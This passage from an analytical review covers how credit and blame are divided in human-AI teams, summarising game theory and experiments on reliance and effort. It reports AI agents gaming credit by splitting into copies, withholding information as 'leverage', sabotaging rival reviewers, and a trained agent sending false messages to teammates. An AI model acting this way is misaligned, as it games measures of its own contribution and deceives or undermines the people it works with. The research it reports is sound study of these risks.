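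*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2022) proves that splitting in two never lowers a member's total Shapley value, provided that duplicates add nothing and a member always adds less to a larger group. *Game-theoretic Payoff Allocation in Multiagent Machine Learning Systems* (Han, 2021) extends the result to any number of copies. The total Shapley value keeps rising as copies are added, while the total Banzhaf value is unchanged by the first copy and never rises with later ones. Experiments in which one participant in a shared image-recognition project posed as up to four agreed with the theory.

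The drawback of this protection is that the shares given by the Banzhaf value do not add up to the team's result. With two copies of the AI, the three members receive 75 in total, so a manager with 100 to divide would have 25 left over.

Returns don't diminish on the bus report, because the analyst and the AI are worth more together than apart. In the extreme case, a report worth 100 requires both the analyst and at least one copy of the AI. A single AI then gets 50. Splitting in two lowers its total to 33.3, because a copy gets credit only if the analyst joins before any copy does. That happens in half of the possible orders with one copy and in a third of them with two. For the original bus report, the effect of splitting depends on what kind of agents the manager thinks the AI consists of.

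| How the manager counts the AI | AI's total Shapley value | Analyst's Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 40 | 60 |
| Two interchangeable agents | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Two specialists, both necessary | 43.3 | 56.7 |

A supplier paid by Shapley value would therefore rather describe its product as a reader and a drafter than as two general assistants, even if the software were identical.

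Under difference rewards, interchangeable members all receive zero, so copying can't raise the AI's credit and can reduce it to zero. If the team needs both the analyst and at least one copy of the AI, a single AI earns a difference reward of 100, but two copies each earn zero because the team could spare either one. An AI that learned to duplicate everything the analyst does would also reduce the analyst's difference reward to zero without improving the report.

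How team members are counted matters more now that an AI such as Kimi K2.6 can direct hundreds of sub-agents. If an analyst could have done a job alone, and so could any one of 300 sub-agents that the manager counted as separate teammates, the AI's combined Shapley value would be 99.7 out of 100. A simple solution is to count everything that one supplier runs as a single member. A city can usually do this because the software's logs record which agent started which. It is harder in a market where people selling data can register under false names, the case that worried Han and colleagues.

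### Inflated contribution scores

Participants can manipulate some contribution scores without using false names. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies ten participants who train one image-recognition model together while keeping their own data private. Hospitals might do this to pool what they know about rare diseases without sharing patients' records. A central server combines everyone's updates and scores each participant with a version of the Shapley value. The researchers had the participant with the lowest score add a small amount of artificial data, chosen to raise its score.

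They tested this with three sets of images and three kinds of model. In all nine combinations, the participant rose from last place to between second and seventh. It also rose when they repeated the test with leave-one-out scores. The table shows four of the nine combinations.

| Images and model | Rank before | Rank after | Joint model's accuracy before | Joint model's accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
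| Everyday objects, ResNet-18 | 10 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Everyday objects, WRN-28-10 | 10 | 6 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| Clothing, WRN-28-10 | 10 | 7 | 64.5% | 60.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 10 | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |

The manipulation had mixed effects on accuracy, although the researchers conclude that it does no harm. Accuracy rose in three of the nine combinations, once by seven points. The artificial data represented categories that the participant's own data lacked, so the participant may have deserved some of the extra credit. In the other six combinations, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.4 points while the participant's credit went up. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but a participant shouldn't rise in the ranking as the joint model gets worse.

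The scores did reveal simple free riding, since a participant that contributed nothing useful stayed in eighth to tenth place out of ten. A common filter that discards unusual updates detected the more careful manipulation in at most 2% of rounds, which is less often than picking one of the ten participants at random would have.

### Less blame for a worse report

Team members can also manipulate how a manager divides blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic) defines the blame for a disappointing result as the gap between what the team achieved and the best it could have achieved. The paper proves that dividing this gap by Shapley value can give a member less blame when it performs worse.

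Suppose the AI can write either a plain draft or an ambitious one, and the analyst has time only for light editing. With perfect editing, the ambitious draft would become a report worth 100.

| | Plain draft | Ambitious draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the report with light editing | 80 | 70 |
| Value of the report with perfect editing | 85 | 100 |
| AI's Shapley blame | 7.5 | 5 |
| Analyst's Shapley blame | 12.5 | 25 |

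The AI's Shapley blame is based on how much better the report would be if the AI had chosen the best draft for that editing, averaged over the analyst's light editing and perfect editing. For the plain draft, the improvements are 0 with light editing and 15 with perfect editing, which average 7.5. For the ambitious draft, they are 10 and 0, which average 5. The AI therefore gets less blame for the ambitious draft, even though it produces the worse report with the analyst's light editing. If the AI's training reward depended on Shapley blame, it would learn to write the ambitious draft anyway.

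Blaming the AI only for the improvement it could have made given the analyst's actual editing solves this problem. The AI's blame is then 0 for the plain draft and 10 for the ambitious one. But the agents' blame may not add up to the team's shortfall under this rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues demonstrate this with four agents who all fail to act when the team needs some of them to. The percentages below follow from their definitions.

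| Agents who needed to act | Total blame, each agent's own improvement | Total blame, Banzhaf | Total blame, Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 400% | 50% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 0% | 150% | 100% |

When one agent would have been enough to prevent the loss, each of the four could have prevented all of it, so each gets all the blame. When two were needed, no agent could have prevented the loss alone, so none gets any blame. The Banzhaf value, which resisted copying, assigns 50% too much blame in the second case.

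Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning blame can meet four reasonable requirements at once: blame adds up to the shortfall, members who matter equally get equal blame, members who never matter get none, and nobody gets more blame for performing better. An engineer can drop the first requirement, but a manager who has to divide a fixed penalty can't, and so has to accept that someone may gain by doing worse.

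In one of their simulations, two agents controlled the same character on a grid. The second agent could override the first but incurred a penalty each time, so it decided when to override based on how often it believed the first made mistakes. Some incorrect beliefs gave the second agent lower Shapley blame than correct ones did. An AI trained to minimize this blame could therefore improve its score by misjudging its partner.

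### Relative pay and sabotage

In 1989 the economist Edward Lazear argued that paying workers for outperforming their colleagues encourages them to sabotage those colleagues as well as to work harder. Firms may therefore do better with smaller gaps in pay.

A simple model illustrates the argument. Each of two workers earns p for every point by which their output exceeds the other's. A worker can widen the gap by effort e, which costs e²/2, or by sabotage s, which lowers the other's output by s and costs s²/(2b). The smaller b is, the harder sabotage is. An extra point of lead is worth p whichever way the worker gets it, so both choose

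e = p and s = b × p

Raising p increases effort and sabotage together. The value of p that produces the most output after subtracting these costs is

p = (1 − b) / (1 + b)

which is 1 if sabotage is impossible but only 1/3 if b = 0.5. If the firm sets p = 1 anyway when b = 0.5, each worker's output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while effort and sabotage cost each of them 0.75. They would be better off if neither did anything.

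Something usually deters people from sabotage, such as guilt or the risk of discovery. Nothing deters an AI in training unless the engineer subtracts a penalty from its reward, so rewarding an AI for outperforming the analyst would be especially risky. A difference reward is less dangerous, because spoiling the analyst's part of today's report lowers the AI's own credit. But it can encourage the AI to weaken the analyst's ability to work alone.

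### Withholding without a reward for it

Some AI agents withhold help even when they gain nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same language model in a 20-round game. Each copy had tasks that required pieces of information held by others. A copy could send a piece without penalty and still keep it, and the instructions told every copy to maximize the group's total revenue. The best strategy for each copy was to request the pieces it needed and send whatever others requested.

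The researchers had software take over one side of the exchange at a time to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a share of the number completed under perfect cooperation.

| Model | Normal game | Software makes all requests | Software answers all requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
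| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The three OpenAI models did well once they no longer had to decide whether to share. In o3's private notes, 39% of entries contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

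The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In the normal game it answered about 95% of requests, and it completed fewer tasks when software sent the requests. The software messaged every agent that held a missing piece, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages. All of these models are also old.

No credit rule caused the withholding, since a sender's own revenue was the same whether or not it shared, and the instructions favored sharing. But a credit rule did reduce it: when the researchers paid senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks and GPT-5-mini about 75% more. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, did about 5% worse. Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions, with no bonus, raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. A bonus for sharing rewards visible activity, but agents couldn't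 earn it by sending the same piece repeatedly because the game canceled duplicate messages.

Even one uncooperative member can do a lot of damage. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes four AI agents sharing a fishery. With GPT-4.1-mini, the fish lasted all 12 rounds when everyone cooperated, but only about five on average when one agent was told to exploit or deceive the others. Here, too, the agent was uncooperative because of its instructions, not because of a credit rule.

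### Tests that change the rule

To find out whether a credit rule causes sabotage, researchers have to change the rule and keep everything else the same. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did this with pairs of agents, one of which followed a script. The other could either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a cost k to discover a danger facing its partner. Warning the partner was worth 1 to the pair, and the agent received a share α of that. Helping therefore paid for the agent only if

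α > 0.35 + k

With an equal split, a selfish agent would help at a cost of 0.10 but not at 0.20, although the pair gains from helping in both cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this formula closely. It never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when its share was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the threshold, but it still helped in 46% of all the cases where helping would lower its own payoff. Fable 5 helped in 98% of those cases. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and in their written reasoning they sometimes accepted the loss to protect the partner.

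These results are consistent with the finding that promised bonuses don't make models work harder. The prompt told each agent to maximize its payoff, so GPT-5.6 Sol was following an instruction, and it could choose not to help. A company that tells its AI to maximize its own measured contribution could get similar behavior without training it.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two submission rules in simulated scientific conferences where authors also review their rivals' papers. Under one rule, every author could submit three papers per round. Under the other, authors with better past scores could submit more, so reviewers had more to gain from giving a rival a low score. The table shows how often reviewers unfairly marked a rival down when they had the opportunity.

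| Reviewer | Same limit for everyone | Limit depends on past scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that maximizes its own acceptances | 10% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 14% | 10% |

The program responded as Lazear's argument predicts, DeepSeek responded less, and Qwen's rate fell. Group membership had a larger effect on the language models. When some DeepSeek agents belonged to a secret alliance with a shared goal, they sabotaged outsiders 75% of the time, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the alliance. An alliance of k members has a reason to do this, because any conference place it frees is k times as likely to go to one of its papers. But members still sabotaged outsiders 39% of the time when the researchers told them to count only their own papers. AI agents given a team reward that leaves out the analyst they work with might likewise sabotage the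 analyst.

These language models were following prompts. The closest test with trained agents is in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained teams of 6 or 16 agents to maximize their combined reward while sending each other messages. They then switched one agent to its own reward and trained it further while its teammates stayed the same. Finally, they let the teammates train again. The table shows average scores per agent.

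| Task | Team before the switch | Teammates after the switch | Switched agent | Teammates after retraining | Switched agent after that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring a map | 67.1 | 45.6 | 103.7 | 60.8 | 32.9 |
| Exploring half of a map | 52.9 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Reaching assigned places | 29.1 | 8.9 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

The switched agent learned to send false information about what it saw. On the mapping tasks, only the first agent to reach a square earned a reward for it, so misleading the others left more squares for the switched agent. It was not directly rewarded for harming the others. When Blumenkamp and Prorok separated the agents so that they no longer competed for the same squares, the ability to send false messages made no difference to the scores.

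Some individual reward can help a team. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) trained agents on different mixtures of personal, team and group-wide rewards. Groups could earn over 30% more when agents partly pursued personal or smaller-team goals than when every agent pursued the group's goals. The danger in the mapping tasks came from combining individual reward with competition for a limited supply.

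The retrained teammates learned to protect themselves, and the switched agent ended up with less than it had earned as a cooperative member. An analyst could also learn to distrust a misleading AI, but only after noticing that something was wrong. Dependence may be harder to notice, because the AI's help remains accurate while the analyst's own skills decline. Apparently no one has tested whether an AI trained on a difference reward would learn to cause that decline. Researchers could train the same assistant with a remeasured baseline and with a frozen one, then compare how well its partners work alone.

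## Whether people work less when an AI shares the result

Sharing the bus report with an AI can also change how hard the analyst works. Suppose the AI has drafted the maintenance chapter, and the analyst could spend another hour checking its figures. An analyst who responds only to incentives will do so if

share × value > cost

where the value is how much the hour would improve the report, the share is the part of that improvement the analyst receives in pay or reputation, and the cost is how much the analyst dislikes the work. An AI could therefore lead the analyst to skip the check in three ways.

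| What happens | Value of the hour | Analyst's share | Analyst's gain | Analyst's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The analyst checks | 8 | 100% | 8 | 5 |
| Free riding | 8 | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| Reasonable reliance on the AI | 3 | 100% | 3 | 5 |
| Lost motivation | 8 | 100% | 8 | 9 |

Free riding is wasteful because the analyst skips an hour of work that would have added 8 in value for 5 in effort, and a better credit rule can prevent it. Reliance on the AI is reasonable when its figures are nearly always right, because an hour of checking then takes more effort than it is worth, and a credit rule that made the analyst check anyway would be a mistake. An analyst who has lost motivation finds the same hour harder to face, perhaps because checking a machine's work is duller than writing, or because the analyst misses having a colleague.

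Researchers can distinguish free riding, sensible reliance on the AI, and a loss of motivation by changing one condition at a time. People who are free riding should work harder when their pay depends more on their own work, even if the AI stays the same. People who are relying on the AI sensibly should check it less as it gets more accurate, even if they are paid only for their own accuracy, and any loss in the results should be no greater than the value of the effort saved. If motivation is the problem, people's effort should change when researchers change only a teammate's label from "person" to "machine".

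There is less reason to expect people to free ride when they work with an AI than when they work with another person. In Holmström's theorem, people slack because they split the money, and an AI takes no share. A city analyst whose raise depends on the report's value keeps the whole gain from an extra hour of work, with or without the AI. The risk is greater with a flat bonus for any acceptable report. If the AI's draft is already acceptable, improving it earns the analyst nothing, even if it would save the city money.

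In the relevant experiments, people worked with AI systems they hadn't trained. Nobody rewarded the AI, so only the people had incentives.

### Advertisements made with a person or an AI

The largest experiment, Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026), compared AI teammates with human ones. It randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either an AI agent (1,258 people) or another person (976 people), and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, could chat, write text and choose images in a shared workspace, but couldn't submit finished ads. Participants didn't know in advance which kind of partner they had, but about 95% of those with an AI partner realized it was an AI.

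In both groups, everyone earned $9 and could win a $100 prize based on how many ads they made and how good the ads were. Only two people won, so the prizes averaged about nine cents per participant, a weak incentive if people guessed the odds correctly.

People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner, but they sent 56% more messages, many of them instructions or plans. They also submitted 50% more ads per person. Ju and Aral's estimates imply about 5.9 ads for each person with an AI and 3.9 for each person in a human pair, so a human pair still made more in total, about 7.8. Independent raters scored the AI teams' text a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and their images slightly lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team performed equally well.

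The messages suggest that people moved their effort from typing to giving directions. A researcher who counted only edits would miss this shift and conclude that the AI had made people lazy. People also handed over more work after seeing that the AI was good at it, which looks like reasonable reliance. In the minutes after someone praised the AI's work, the AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, while praise between two people had no such effect.

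The experiment can't measure free riding, because pay was the same throughout and nobody worked alone. Human pairs also needed both members to confirm each ad before submitting it, so some of their slower pace was probably time spent agreeing.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble included people working alone without AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in 2026, analyzes data on 791 of the company's professionals, 776 of whom completed all the surveys. In one-day online workshops in 2024, they developed product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, and gave some individuals and some pairs an AI tool based on GPT-4.

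The company offered recognition as the reward, promising to present the best proposals to the heads of the business units. It chose the best within each condition, so people using AI didn't compete with people working without it. The working paper by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) also reports how long participants worked, which is not in the main text of the published version. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. A standard deviation measures how widely the quality scores varied among those people.

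| Who did the work | Quality of the proposal | Time spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | About the same |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | −16.4% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | −12.7% |

People who used the AI spent less time on the task and produced better proposals, so the shorter time is poor evidence of slacking. Pairs without AI took about as long as individuals, so there was no sign that sharing recognition with a colleague made people work shorter hours. That is a weak test, though, because someone can sit through a joint call without contributing much.

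People who worked alone with the AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than people who worked alone without it, by 0.46 standard deviations, which is also evidence against lost motivation. They may find the tool less exciting after a year of use than they did after a day.

People with AI showed one sign of thinking less carefully. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, but people with AI did so only about 37% of the time. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have been too encouraging, or that people had absorbed the ideas less deeply when AI helped write them. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average because the AI had improved the ideas so much.

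### Recruiters with better and worse advice

People can't free ride on shared pay if they are paid only for their own accuracy. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters their usual rates for an hour, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the applicants were good enough at math for an interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's math, so the right answers were known.

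Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate their AI was. The recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications and got feedback on them. The table shows results for the other 32, calculated from Dell'Acqua's estimates.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter | Seconds per application |
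| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI makes people "fall asleep at the wheel", and that employers may get better results from a worse AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as those with no AI. The difference arose mainly because recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer than those with no AI. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, didn't differ significantly.

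The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which gave more weight to confident decisions, but that difference was only marginally statistically significant.

Collins (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with the better AI weren't relying on it too much. That AI was right 85% of the time on its own, so they would have scored about ten points higher by following it. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it often enough to lose about 14 points. If the bonus rose in proportion to accuracy, going from 74% to 85% would have earned a recruiter about $2 more, which may not have been enough to overcome a professional's confidence in their own judgment.

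Collins also notes that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the percentages. They said one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear which of these differences changed how long people spent. Collins expects the time result to hold up better than the accuracy result, and it probably will, because the difference in time is much larger relative to its margin of error.

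### How the size of a bonus affects checking

Dell'Acqua's paper also contains a mathematical model, which is useful for separating reliance from free riding. A recruiter sees the AI's evidence about a candidate and can either follow it or pay a cost to find out the truth. The recruiter checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × reward for being right > cost of checking

Suppose half the candidates are suitable, and a check costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth. A recruiter who receives the full value of right decisions will check whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. The figures in the table are calculated from the model's formulas.

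| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates checked | Final accuracy | Final accuracy minus cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

The third column shows Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result, that a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. Accuracy falls at first as the AI improves, because recruiters stop checking cases where the AI is probably, but not certainly, right. The last column subtracts the recruiter's effort, and it rises with every improvement in the AI. The team is better off each time, so checking less is reasonable in this example. An employer who ignores the recruiter's effort will see only the lost accuracy.

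If the recruiter receives only half the value of a right decision, checking is worthwhile for the recruiter only when the chance of an error is above 20%. With the 87.5% AI, the share of candidates checked falls from 41% to 26%, and errors rise from 1.6% to 3.7%. The saved effort isn't worth the extra errors, so this part of the decline is free riding. The employer can undo it by restoring the recruiter's share. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but the experiment used the same pay rule for every group, so it couldn't test this.

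In the model, a check always reveals the truth. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help, so many of their checks would have made the decision worse.

### When an AI replaces a teammate

*Super Mario Meets AI* (2025), a laboratory experiment by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, used a team bonus. In it, 110 two-person teams played a Super Mario game in which players have a minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams. According to Harvard Business Review, which interviewed Kogut, the AI on its own collected more ingredients per round than the average person (7.5 compared with 6.4).

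Teams nevertheless got worse when the AI joined. In the first round afterwards, they collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last one.

An abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* reports that people also put in less effort and trusted their teams less. Kogut, who teaches at Columbia Business School, attributes the drop in motivation and effort to a loss of sociability, based on surveys during and after the game. The school also reports that individual players became less productive and disliked playing with the AI even when it earned them a larger bonus. In the surveys, 84% preferred their human teammates.

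Free riding is a poor explanation for this. The team bonus gave people a share of whatever the stronger player collected, but that was also true before the AI arrived. Free riding also can't explain why players bumped into each other more often, or why the gap closed within six minutes of play. Each team shared the screen with a second team, and when an AI joined one of them, the other did worse as well, although both of its members were still human.

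People probably needed time to learn how the AI moved, and some enjoyed the game less without a friend beside them. The most skilled players adapted best, and their teams collected slightly more with the AI. The analyst and a new AI might likewise have a bad first month for reasons that changing the analyst's raise wouldn't fix.

### Looking without seeing

People can also miss more problems even when they try just as hard. *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) describes an experiment in which Dietlind Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin had 42 people inspect images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred, and people had to move a tool over each part of a board to see it clearly, which let the researchers record where each person looked and for how long. Half the participants received boards that a robot called Panda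 had already inspected and marked.

People who worked after the robot and people who worked alone searched for about the same time, covered about the same area, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility. But those who worked after the robot found fewer defects later in the session, once they had seen it do well. The original paper, *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), reports that of the five defects the robot missed, they found an average of 3.3, while people working alone found 4.2.

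Cymek's group was looking for social loafing, psychologists' term for working less hard in a group than alone. Its result is harder to classify, because the participants apparently didn't decide to do less and believed they were trying as hard as people who worked alone. Their attention seems to have slipped because they had learned to expect clean boards. They found fewer defects without saving the effort that would make it reasonable to look less closely at a board that is probably clean.

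A similar loss may occur when people check published research. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, teams tried to reproduce the results of papers and looked for errors in them. Teams without AI found significantly more major errors than teams assisted by AI, which found 0.4 more per team than teams that let the AI lead. The teams using AI may have paid less attention, trusted the AI too much or lost time using it.

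### Changing the label and the pay

In most of these experiments, replacing a person with an AI changed several things at once, including how well the teammate worked. *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping the teammates' behavior the same for all participants. In the online experiment, each team member was responsible for one segment of the work but could watch the others' segments and step in. All the teammates were computer programs, but they were clearly labeled as artificial for some participants and presented with human-like cues for others.

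Some participants received a fixed payment, while others were in teams that competed. Under both pay schemes, people put about a third less effort into making up for their teammates' shortfalls when those teammates looked human.

If people lost interest in working beside machines, one would expect the opposite result. The other two causes can't explain the difference either. The teammates behaved identically, so stepping in was equally useful whatever the label, and people under the same scheme had the same financial reason to do it. The label must have changed how people felt about stepping in.

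Getu and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people get less personal satisfaction from helping a teammate they see as human. Other possible reasons are that people think a human colleague should finish their own part, or that taking it over would be rude, whereas a program can't be offended.

People stepped in even under fixed pay, when helping earned them nothing. The formula at the start of this discussion predicts no help in that case, so it leaves out something important about how people behave in teams. But the experiment doesn't show that pay is irrelevant. The label had a similar effect under both pay schemes, but total effort could still have been higher under one of them.

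The result suggests that the analyst on the bus report may be more willing to repair a weak chapter written by an AI than one written by a colleague. That would help the city, but under a team reward the AI would get even more credit for drafts the analyst repaired.

A newer problem with online experiments on effort is that participants may be using AI themselves. Belotti and colleagues found that, at the usual rates of pay, having a language model do any of the eight standard effort tasks they studied costs a small fraction of what a participant earns. Getu and colleagues' task required people to watch teammates and step in, which is probably harder to hand over to an AI than a list of sums. But unless researchers supervise participants, it will become difficult to tell people who work less from people who secretly use AI to do the work.

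### How much of this is about credit

Of these experiments, only the one by Getu and colleagues compared pay schemes, and it didn't include a scheme that paid people for their own work alone. The others held pay fixed and changed the teammate or the tool. They can show that people type less, check less or enjoy the work less with an AI, but not that sharing credit with it is the cause. The recruiters shared no pay with anyone, and how long they spent still depended on which AI they had, which suggests that an AI can affect effort even when pay isn't shared.

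The clearest evidence that credit matters comes from studies of whether people use AI, rather than how hard they work beside it. Almog's freelancers followed less AI advice when an evaluator could see how often they relied on it, and the medical-device company's staff sent fewer pointless queries once the company lowered its quota. Both groups changed how they used AI in response to what earned credit. An employer who judged Almog's freelancers by effort would have favored those whose reliance was visible, who took slightly longer but did worse.

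To measure free riding, researchers could randomly pay some people for the corrections they make, others for the final result and others a flat fee. Under each scheme, some people would use the same AI and others would work without it. If the gap between the flat fee and the other schemes were larger with the AI than without it, sharing the result with an AI would have made free riding worse.

### Paying people to check an AI

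Employers have to decide how to pay people who review an AI's work without waiting for that experiment. The evidence so far shows problems with several obvious schemes.

Paying for time is the simplest option. The people inspecting circuit boards spent as much time as those working alone but missed more, so a timesheet wouldn't have revealed any problem. A log of which pages the analyst opened would have the same limitation.

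Paying an analyst for each mistake found gives them a direct reason to look for mistakes, but also a reason to want more of them. The analyst can grab credit by giving the AI vague instructions, which will lead to a worse draft, and then earning a bonus for fixing it.

Paying reviewers for successful corrections without penalizing bad ones gives them a reason to reverse decisions that are probably right. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 85 right. A reviewer who reverses all 100 collects a bonus for 15 successful corrections but also makes 85 right decisions wrong. To prevent this, the scheme has to deduct something for each right decision the reviewer reverses. If the deduction equals the bonus, the reviewer can expect to gain from a reversal only when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right.

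Paying for the accuracy of the final result, as Dell'Acqua did, avoids these problems. The recruiters couldn't earn more by wasting time or by making the AI look bad. But someone has to know the right answer soon enough to base pay on it. Dell'Acqua had test scores for every candidate, but the city won't know for years whether the electric buses saved money.

A manager could get around this by planting a few known errors in the AI's drafts and paying the analyst based on how many the analyst catches. This would measure attention directly, including lapses like those the people with the robot didn't notice in themselves. It would also make errors more common, which might keep the analyst from learning to expect error-free drafts. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, and someone has to remove any the analyst misses before the council reads the report.

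These schemes do little good if the AI is better than the reviewer. Recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate would have needed an incentive to check less, or to check only the candidates about whom they knew something the AI didn't.

### Working against the AI

The analyst might also want the AI to do badly. Suppose the manager credits the analyst with the difference between the joint report and what the AI could have written alone, which is 100 − 30 = 70. If the analyst keeps the notes on the depots out of the shared files, the AI's solo report might be worth only 20. The joint report might fall to 95, because the AI's drafts now need more repair. The analyst's credit would then rise to 95 − 20 = 75, even though the city gets a worse report. An AI could similarly gain from making the analyst dependent on it, except that the analyst can plan it.

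Independent evidence shows that workers resist technology to protect their position, but little of it shows them sabotaging AI assistants. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reviews some of the field research. Workers on platforms that manage them by algorithm negotiate with the automated controls, resist them or accept them, depending on whether they feel the system respects their professional autonomy. Researchers call such resistance, individual or collective, "algoactivism". Surgeons facing robotic systems practiced outside the approved channels, partly to preserve their status. In both cases, the technology threatened people's control over their work. An assistant that drafts chapters on request may provoke less resistance than software that sets a driver's route.

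Almog's experiment is closer to the analyst's situation because the freelancers were using an AI that gave advice. In a later version of the study, Almog (2026) attributes the problem to image concerns, which arise because employers can often see or track how people use AI. The freelancers protected their reputations by ignoring good advice, which made their work less accurate. Because they were randomly assigned to visible or hidden reliance, this is stronger evidence than a survey in which workers describe their own motives. But the freelancers couldn't make the AI's advice worse, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done so.
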